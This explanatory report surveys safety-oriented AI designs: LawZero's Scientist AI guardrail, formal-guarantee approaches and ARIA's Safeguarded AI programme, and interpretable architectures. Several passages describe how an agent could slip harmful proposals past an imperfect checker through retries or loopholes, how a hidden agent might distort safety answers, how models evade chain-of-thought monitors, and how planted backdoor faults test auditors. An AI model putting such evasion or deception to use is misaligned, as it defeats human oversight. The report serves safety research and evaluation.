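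Measuring ability has already been difficult. LawZero found that most open models it tried scored worse on benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio attributes this to developers fitting the models too closely to the tests. A fair comparison would therefore need a third model, given the same amount of further training on ordinary data.

Bengio said that Scientist AI can use transformers or whatever else works best, because only the objective and the presentation of the data change. The project can therefore use improvements that companies make to their networks. The performance bet is that a network will learn as much from the new objective as from predicting text. Bengio predicts that it will learn more, because a network that learns causes should perform better in unfamiliar situations, but this has not yet been shown.

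If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to adopt the method. When asked why they had not, Bengio said that competition kept them focused on small improvements and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars.

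### How good a checker has to be

LawZero's immediate aim is more modest. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), its staff of about 40 wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and it has not decided what the eventual product will be. The performance bet is easier to win if the immediate goal is only a guardrail.

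The Predictor would still have to understand what those models propose. Suppose an agent submits 3,000 lines of new code for a payment system, and two changes that look harmless separately would together let an outsider move money. The Predictor does not have to write the code, but it has to work out what the two changes do together. Checking is often easier than inventing, as with a mathematical proof that sets out every step, but it can be harder when the inventor is trying to hide something.

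An honest checker that could not analyze the code would report uncertainty, and the guardrail would block the change. This is safe, but a checker much less capable than the agent would block much of the agent's most valuable work.

Computing power presents a similar problem. Wiblin suggested in the interview that a checker as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed. Bengio added that a checker might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but he warned that an agent could find loopholes in a checker less intelligent than itself. LawZero's experiments could measure how far a company can shrink the checker before this happens.

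Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a checker misses one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learned from earlier refusals could do better. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest "hopeless" for any imperfect guardrail. Developers would have to limit retries and keep records of refusals out of the agent's training.

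Wiblin said that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did the job less well. If Mythos had a hidden aim, the monitor might share it. A Scientist AI trained differently would be less likely to share it, even if it were less capable. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor's estimates with other, partly independent controls, so that one failure would not leave the agent unchecked.

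### When prediction turns into action

A good Predictor has to model people and AI systems that have goals. To forecast what a fraudster will do next, it must represent the fraudster's plans. Bengio and colleagues argue that it can do this without adopting those plans, much as a detective can. If the data suggested that a hostile agent was active, an honest Predictor would assign a high probability to the harms that agent might cause, which would make the guardrail stricter.

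The paper acknowledges that something like an agent could still form inside the network's weights and give plausible explanations while distorting its answers about safety. It argues that such an agent would have to appear in the Explainer's statements or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. But training penalises average error across many questions, so a few wrong answers about rare dangers might barely change the average. The paper requires a minimum share of safety questions in training to reduce this risk.

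Forecasts can also influence what they describe. Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot decide between them. In LawZero's design, a published forecast q must satisfy

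q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q),

and where several values do, ordinary software outside the network chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. This puts the choice where people can inspect it. The choice is still a decision about the world, so someone has to be responsible for the rule.

Consequence-invariance also allows some steering. The July paper describes a number that moves up or down at random, with odds that depend on the published forecast. The condition prevents a Predictor from pulling the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull in one direction must have a mirror image in the other. Pulling it towards zero from both sides is symmetrical, so the condition permits it. The paper notes this limit but does not analyse how much protection the condition would give in realistic cases.

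The simplest way to turn a Predictor into an agent is to put it in a loop. A short program could list possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each would achieve a user's goal, carry out the best one and start again, all without retraining the network. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled that this had once been a criticism of the plan. Bengio replied that he intends to do much the same thing, while preserving the Predictor's safety properties. In his agentic version, the same network would choose actions and estimate their harm, and it would learn from records of what earlier agents did, without reinforcement learning.

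Such a loop resembles LeCun's planner, with estimated probabilities in place of a written cost function. A wider search would likewise favour actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates. Bengio proposes to train both parts together so that the agent avoids areas where the harm estimates are unreliable, which requires the network to detect those areas. He has said he can extend the mathematics to such agents, but the July paper does not cover them.

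The design also can't protect against a user who builds the loop and leaves out the guardrail. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail, or tell the system to fend for itself, and looks to governments and treaties to prevent that. The risk is greatest if LawZero succeeds, because a Predictor that is better at forecasting the results of actions would let anyone with a copy of its weights build a more capable agent.

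## World models with formal guarantees

LawZero's Predictor would be a neural network, so nobody could rule out a wrong estimate of harm by inspecting the network. Guaranteed safe AI replaces the estimate with a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the name for a family of designs in which a powerful AI may act only after a checker has confirmed a mathematical limit on the risk. Its co-authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell. Any such proof starts from a description of the world, and most of the dispute about the approach concerns that description.

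### A model, a specification and a verifier

The designs have three components. The world model is a mathematical description of a system's possible states and what can happen after each action. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model. The AI can be of any kind, including a language model whose workings nobody understands.

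Developers can build each component more or less rigorously. Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5, with a black-box simulator learned from data at level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully audited at level 3. They rate verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at level 1 and a proven upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

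Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification, which in simplified form reads

P(someone comes to harm under the AI, but would not if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

Both sides of the comparison assume the same conditions, such as weather and equipment failures, so only the harm that the AI adds counts against it. LawZero's guardrail uses a similar comparison. An AI that did nothing would meet this specification, so engineers need a second one for the task the AI is meant to do.

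LeCun's planner always searches for a lower cost. A safety specification, by contrast, must be fully satisfiable, so that a system gains nothing by optimizing further once it has met the specification.

### A battery that must not overheat

Suppose an AI controls a large battery that supports a town's power grid. Once a minute it chooses how much power to take in or give out, up to the hardware's limit of one megawatt. The cells must stay at or below 50°C. Engineers write the world model as

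Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + 2pₜ² − 0.1 (Tₜ − Aₜ),

where T is the temperature of the cells, p is the power in megawatts and A is the temperature of the air. Using the battery heats the cells, and cooler air takes heat away. The model does not forecast the weather. It allows A to be anything up to 35°C.

The controller is a small neural network. The verifier has to show that when the cells are above 48°C, the network never chooses more than 0.8 megawatts. It can do this by calculating limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Two sums complete the proof. If the cells are at 48°C or below and the battery runs at full power, their next temperature is at most

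0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 35 + 2 × 1² = 48.7.

If they are between 48°C and 50°C, it is at most

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 35 + 2 × 0.8² = 49.78.

A battery that starts at or below 50°C therefore stays in that range under any permitted weather and any network output within its limits. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences of weather and outputs to try.

Equipment can also fail. Suppose that, in the model, the cooling system with its spare fans has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any minute, and the proof counts every failure as a violation. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the risk over a week is at most about 10⁻⁵, well within a limit of 10⁻⁴.

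The engineers assumed, rather than proved, the heating and cooling rates, the maximum air temperature, the accuracy of the thermometer and the failure rate. If the cells age and the 2 in the formula becomes a 3, an hour at 0.8 megawatts could take them to about 54°C. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but it would no longer apply to the battery.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of such errors. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is proven safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

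(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per minute, this comes to about 99% over a week. The remaining 1% is a thousand times the risk the engineers proved. People have to estimate ε from tests and experience, because the verifier can't supply it.

The paper therefore recommends monitoring the system in use. If the cells warm faster than the model allows, a backup controller takes over. Switching the battery off might be dangerous, for instance if a hospital depends on it, so the backup must bring the system to a safe state. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, describes a version of this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier only has to show that the main controller keeps the system in a condition from which a simpler, more cautious controller can rescue it. A proof covering the next few steps is enough, because the system can switch to the backup while a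 rescue is still possible.

### Why people must be able to read the model

An engineer who remembers a 38°C summer day can object to the 35 in the battery's model. A video predictor such as V-JEPA 2 might forecast overheating more accurately than the formula, but its numbers are unlabelled, so nobody could check its assumptions this way or write the 50°C limit directly in terms of those numbers. Dalrymple insists that teams of people audit the world model because every proof assumes it is true.

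Writing a model of a national grid by hand would take far too long. Dalrymple planned for frontier AI models to propose additions and corrections in conversation with experts. People would then review each change, much as programmers review one another's code. He would limit these AI models to roughly human ability. The AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable than people, since a simple program can catch mistakes in its proofs.

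People are much harder to model than batteries. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, just as the battery's proof holds for all air temperatures up to 35°C. But covering more possibilities leaves fewer actions that can be proven safe. If the engineers allowed for air at 45°C, the most power the battery could safely use near its limit would fall to 0.5 megawatts. If they allowed for 60°C, the proof would fail even with the battery idle. Similarly, if a model allowed for any human response to an AI, a verifier could approve very little.

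### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs are usually much harder to find than to check. The battery's proof works because 50°C acts as a barrier that no permitted step can cross. In a grid with thousands of interacting parts, the barrier would be a complicated boundary in thousands of dimensions, which no engineer could write down. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes training a neural network to find such boundaries. A small, trusted program then checks the result. If the network has made a mistake, the check fails, so nobody has to trust the network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

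Computer-checked proofs became far easier to obtain in 2026. When Ammann answered the critics, the share of miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, that AI systems could solve had just risen from 26% to 63% within a year. AI systems have since proved new research results. Verification is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was when the 2024 paper appeared. But a better prover can't detect that the battery has aged, so its proofs would still describe the battery as it was before.

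AI-written proofs help most with software, because engineers can describe a program and the rules of its programming language exactly. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Until recently, such verification was uncommon because it took so much expert labour.

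AI can also turn an opaque network into code that people can verify. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated process that extracted a Python program from a neural network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training set. The speaker called this a toy example. It was also easy to specify, because everyone agrees on what correct addition is, while no comparable definition exists for something like good medical advice.

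In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, because the code has to be correct in every case, not only the cases someone thought to test. But proofs don't protect against gaps in the specification, which a capable AI could exploit much as a planner exploits errors in its world model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

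The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan had three parts: building tools for writing models and checking proofs, training AI systems to use them, and applying the results to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains.

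ARIA went ahead with the tools part, opening it with a £3.5 million call (ARIA, 2024). It then funded 22 theory projects to produce a shared mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a further £14.2 million was available for the software and its interfaces. Six more teams took on questions of law and governance, including how to combine different people's views of acceptable risk.

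The machine-learning part did not go ahead as planned. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA (2025) then offered a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. The aim was to show, at least in simulation, that a learned controller with proven limits on its risk could outperform controllers without such limits.

ARIA cancelled the grant before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in the November 2025 interview that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

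ARIA next changed the applications part. Nine teams had started work on it by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish but dropped the planned second phase, in which teams would have used AI in physical systems with guarantees. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA did this because it concluded that the pace of progress had disproved the plan's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

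Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. Another reason for the change, according to her plan, is that timely international agreement on this way of controlling AI had become less likely. Dalrymple had hoped that rival developers would agree to use superhuman AI only under guarantees. He thought they might if they had to wait less than 15 years and could meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would bring. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

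In practice, this work focuses on cybersecurity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to prove important software secure, working in eight-week sprints. It has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software containing AI agents to code running on millions of Android devices.

ARIA does not appear to have announced an AI controller running a physical system under a proven limit on risk. The results it highlights from the applications teams are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. The cancelled grant would have paid for the most direct test of whether a controller with a guarantee can compete with one that has none. ARIA had good reasons to cancel it, but the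 question remains unanswered.

The tools may also make frontier AI more capable. Dalrymple expects companies to train their models on ARIA's openly released software, and he calls this a "win-win" because better provers would make the tools more useful. Improved reasoning would probably help with other work too, so a safety funder has to count this gain in capabilities as a side effect.

### The dispute over physical guarantees

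In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that researchers have confused proofs about software with proofs about the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. They proved that the program would run as designed, but not that the lander would survive the descent, or even that the program would keep running if a transistor failed. Dickson does not expect strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term.

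Ammann accepts that a guarantee applies only to a model, but replies that the model can be accurate without being exact, just as the forecast "at most 35°C" can be true without giving the exact temperature. Engineers then don't need complete measurements of the system's starting state, which Dickson considers unrealistic to obtain. She cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot still beats most people. Ammann notes that this simulation has no certified limit on its error, so the example doesn't show that a rough model can support a guarantee, only that it can be useful.

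Dickson also asks how a customer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which means people also have to trust the hardware.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper, is more dismissive. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the approach "vaporware" and rejected the idea that cautious models of complex systems could be tight enough to be useful. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That objection fails because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring checks whether the model still fits. But he was right that some advocates cite well-understood systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, and powerful general-purpose AI when arguing that it is needed.

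The dispute over synthetic DNA shows that the choice of specification affects both how feasible a proof is and how much safety it provides. Ammann suggests checking every protein that a DNA sequence encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If none could help a virus enter a cell, the sequence could not produce an infectious virus. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that biological proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, would avoid the biology by proving that a synthesis machine makes only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Engineers could plausibly prove that, though the board might still approve something dangerous.

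Omohundro's general advice is to design systems that people can verify, rather than try to prove things about existing systems. This works for a machine with a short list of permitted actions. A reader of Dickson's post explained why it is harder for an AI that acts on the open internet. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of every database it might contact.

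Ammann sets similar limits on where the approach applies. She considers electrical grids and supply chains a good fit and chatbots a poor one, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A grid operator can often rely on the average behaviour of a million households, but the effect of an email depends on who reads it.

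For AI too dangerous to talk to, she proposes accepting only solutions that come with a proof that they are correct and unique. The AI could then either give the one right answer or decline, so it could pass on at most one bit of hidden information. One reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work could take this form. The uniqueness requirement would exclude much of what companies buy frontier models to do, including most writing, advice and research planning, where many answers are acceptable.

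The performance bet therefore looks reasonable for a frontier model that works inside a well-measured system, and poor for a general replacement. The safety bet is also stronger in such systems than for LeCun's planner, because the guarantee covers every action the controller could take, provided the model is right. Ammann adds that how much engineers can rely on AI to help write models and specifications depends on how well aligned that AI is, and she lists this among the programme's open questions. The issue matters more as systems grow. If an AI assistant left one dangerous possibility out of a million-line grid model, it could invalidate every proof built on that model, and the proof checker would not detect the omission.

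## Whether other architectures are easier to understand and oversee

A proof checker can approve an action without anyone understanding the network that proposed it. But formal guarantees suit only a few of the jobs that companies give AI. For the rest, it would help to be able to read the network and find a hidden aim or a faulty rule before it did harm. Some researchers are trying to design networks that are readable from the start, and Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for safety research, invited proposals for them. Whether such a design is worth having depends on how much less capable it is and on how readable ordinary transformers already are.

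### Networks built to be readable

Most attempts to understand a transformer start with neurons, the units in the step that processes each token's list of numbers separately. Each neuron outputs one number, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes that number hard to match to a single concept. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

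In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their formula was

yᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the input to neuron i and yᵢ its output. Take a layer of four neurons. If the inputs are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first neuron keeps about 95% of its input. If all four inputs are 2, each neuron keeps only a quarter. A concept that sits on one neuron therefore gets through almost intact, while a concept spread over four loses most of its strength. More neurons became readable, but the models got worse at predicting text. An extra step that rescales the outputs restored their performance. The researchers came to suspect that it did so partly by letting concepts mix again in the small outputs, which the rescaling made usable.

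In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tried a different limit. They trained existing networks further so that each layer had to express its signals as the sum of a few entries from a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook. A researcher can then record which entries are active and look for what the texts that activate them have in common. Performance fell modestly, but the networks were small, and a codebook entry can still stand for a mixture of things.

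OpenAI's attempt restricts the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest could still do the task, and held each removed part at its average output. The remaining circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction error.

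One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark and another registers its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit uses nine connections. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake when tested, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Safety researchers want results like this because reading the network revealed a failure that nobody had yet seen.

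Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and shows that a substantial fraction of the single weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

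Sparse models may be more useful as tools for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing transformer, with "bridges" that translate signals between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest doing this for a narrow subject such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than interpreting a whole frontier model.

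### A language model sold as interpretable

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presented a language model with 8 billion weights as "the first interpretable model" that can trace each token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to training data. By June the company was offering it to invited customers (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain the design. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts. The model has an extra layer, just before its output, that splits the final list of numbers h into labelled concepts, unlabelled ones and a remainder:

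h = Σᵢ kᵢ Kᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ Uⱼ + ε.

Here kᵢ is the strength of labelled concept i and Kᵢ is its vector, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same for the unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying h by that token's vector, so the score splits into the same parts. If "aspirin" scores 8, the labelled concept "pain relief" might contribute 5, unlabelled concepts 2 and the remainder 1. Removing "pain relief" at this layer would then cut the score to exactly 3.

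The arithmetic is exact, but it covers only the last step, after ordinary transformer layers have done nearly all the computation. The breakdown doesn't show why those layers arrived at "pain relief", or whether the model recommends aspirin because it would help the patient. A concept's label can also be misleading, because training tends to put other information into the concept's strength if that improves prediction. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and counter it by feeding in the correct labels for part of the training.

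The design has a much smaller penalty than weight sparsity. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the weights, and Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for open models that used two to 16 times as much computing power. Over a thousandfold range of training budgets, the penalty stayed small and fixed while the company's measures of interpretability improved. However, those measures mostly test whether the layer works as designed, such as whether it detects the concepts in the automated labels and whether its labelled and unlabelled parts are uncorrelated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that correlations are generally not enough to show that concepts can be changed independently.

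An outside test of such changes went badly. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling 400 short patient cases, and it recognised 51 of the 144 dangerous ones. For each kind of danger, the researchers changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely associated with recognising it. Their best setting, which oddly switched those concepts off, corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers in the physician-written cases but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, which was not a statistically significant difference from the best setting.

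An ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was easier to correct. Basu and colleagues calculated the average difference between its internal signals when it caught a danger and when it missed one, then added a large multiple of that difference to its signals. This corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers and made only four of 65 correct answers wrong. But a multiple one-tenth as large corrected five missed dangers, fewer than the seven that a random change corrected.

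The test is inconclusive. Basu and colleagues describe Steerling's concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so they may fit the task poorly. The researchers also overwrote concept strengths in the concept layer, whereas the August paper steers the model by adding a concept's vector in earlier layers too. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), a second outside group examined what changed inside Steerling when examples in the prompt made its medical answers more overconfident. The group found the largest shifts in generic concepts about procedure and reasoning, so a doctor would learn little from them about why the advice had changed.

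### Ordinary neurons may be cleaner than they looked

Transparent designs are attractive largely because ordinary networks seem tangled. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that ordinary networks are mostly not tangled. Counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles", Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job.

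Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That is a fairly easy test, but the result from switching off neuron outputs doesn't depend on the descriptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model can be described as compactly with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that researchers usually train to separate its signals.

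*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests why neurons have seemed harder to interpret than they are. Earlier researchers mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

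Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), bears more directly on safety. In it, neurons picked without extra training steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

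Critics responded within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their error from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At a minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read the neurons the largest model needs for one token. AI agents can read faster, but then people have to trust the agents' summaries. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that results like Goodfire's depend on the texts used, and proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks and puzzles whose rules a model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these.

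Understanding individual neurons is therefore not enough to understand a whole model, and the same would be true of a new design with as many parts. The 2026 results weaken the case for switching architectures because they come from models that companies already build, without reducing their performance. A transparent design now has to improve on ordinary transformers combined with the latest tools for interpreting them.

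### Whether the tools carry over

A new architecture could also make existing tools useless. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers developed many of their techniques specifically for transformers, and that these techniques have not addressed questions raised by the way Mamba and similar networks store and update information. With attention, a researcher can read off the relative weight given to each earlier token. A state-space layer such as Mamba's keeps only a running summary. From a log of the run, a researcher can still work out how much of each token's contribution remains in that summary, but not what the summary means.

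*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) is the best direct test. It compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The researchers steered each model by adding the average difference between its internal signals when it showed a behaviour and when it did not. This worked on both models but slightly less strongly on Mamba, where the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, compared with 0.2 in the transformer. The researchers had expected Mamba's compressed state to make steering easier. Adding a difference to that state did change behaviour, but combining this with the ordinary method helped only slightly.

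The researchers next used the tuned lens, which translates the signals in each layer into a provisional guess at the next token. The guesses improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. The researchers also trained models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple detector trained only on prompts with "Alice" could pick out the correct answers from the models' internal signals on "Bob" prompts, including for harder questions. So funders need not fear that replacing attention would make a model impossible to inspect. But these tools are fairly coarse, and none of the results suggests that recurrent networks are easier to read than transformers.

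JEPA-style world models are harder to judge. V-JEPA 2's parts are transformers, so methods for studying neurons should apply to them. But the tuned lens wouldn't work, because it translates representations into a model's vocabulary and a JEPA has none. Engineers could train another network to draw the scene a representation stands for, but that network might add plausible details the representation doesn't contain. The kitchen test of V-JEPA 2, which trained a small network on its frozen representations, showed that they contain information about coming actions, but not how a planner would use it. Nobody appears to have traced a JEPA planner's choice through its network the way Gao and colleagues traced the closing of a quotation.

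### Giving up reasoning in words

Mainstream models write out much of their reasoning, which helps people oversee them even without interpretability tools. They need to do this on hard problems because hidden signals move up a layer each time attention passes them from an earlier token to a later one. A chain of reasoning with more steps than a transformer has layers must therefore go through the written text at some point, where a person or another model can read it.

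A design that feeds a hidden vector, rather than a word, back into the network removes that limit. This is attractive for performance because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry 65,536 bits.

In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from rival companies and academics such as Bengio, argued that reading a model's reasoning gives developers a chance to catch an intention to misbehave before the model acts. They warned that this chance is fragile. Models that reason in hidden vectors might not need to write anything down, and they asked developers to consider this when choosing an architecture.

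Reading a model's reasoning is an imperfect check, and evidence from 2026 has reinforced that. Models sometimes leave out what determined an answer, and some can get misbehaviour past a monitor that reads their reasoning. Madsen and colleagues also note that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer. A monitor that misses some bad plans is still better than none, as long as nobody treats a clean transcript as proof of safety.

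How much readable reasoning a new design would lose depends on which part of the system it changes. Hybrids that replace most of their attention can still write out their reasoning, although a recurrent state carries information from token to token within a layer, which loosens the limit on hidden reasoning. Scientist AI would keep much of its reasoning in words, because its Explainer proposes written statements. LeCun's planner would lose the most. V-JEPA 2's planner evaluates thousands of action sequences before each movement and produces only numbers. An engineer can check each plan's score but can't read why the model predicted that a plan would work.

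Researchers can sometimes learn more from a model's internal signals than from its words. Basu and colleagues trained a simple detector on Qwen's internal signals. Given one dangerous case and one harmless one, it ranked the dangerous one higher about 98% of the time, while Qwen's written answers caught only 45% of the dangers. But the detector had learned from cases that doctors had already labelled. A person reading a chain of thought can notice a kind of bad plan that nobody thought to label, and a design that reasons in vectors would need another way to catch such plans.

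### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test of alignability would compare two models that differ only in design, trained on the same data and equally good at the tasks in question. Matching them on computing power alone would favour the less capable model, since it has fewer ways to misbehave. If one design needs more computing power to reach the same ability, that should count against it.

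A separate team would then plant faults in some copies of both models, such as false answers on one subject or sabotage when a certain phrase appears, and leave other copies clean. Auditors who don't know which copies are faulty would get equal time and equally developed tools for each model. They would also get the chain of thought wherever a model writes one, because losing it is one of the disadvantages of switching architectures. The test would mainly measure what share of the faults the auditors find, how often they mistake a clean copy for a faulty one, how well they predict a copy's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, and whether they can repair a fault without damaging anything else. The team should also train some copies to evade the auditors' tools, since a method that works only on models that haven't been trained to evade it is of limited use.

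Controls matter as much as the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead fish. Auditors should therefore test their tools on untrained networks, and compare every repair with a random change, as Basu and colleagues did.

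If auditors find 60% of the faults in one design and 80% in the other, the test needs about 80 faulty copies of each to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to cover models of several sizes, because the safety bet is about what happens as systems grow. Testing planners would require a different version, in which both designs control the same simulated robot and auditors look for harmful plans.

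Nobody appears to have run such a comparison. Paulo and colleagues matched the training text but tested only a few tools on small models. Gao and colleagues matched prediction error but compared the size of circuits, not the detection of faults. Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours, but only in ordinary transformers. LawZero's planned experiments would cover part of the comparison by measuring deception and ability. Guide Labs is perhaps closest to being able to run it, since it has already trained families of models with and without its concept layer, but it would still need planted faults and outside auditors.

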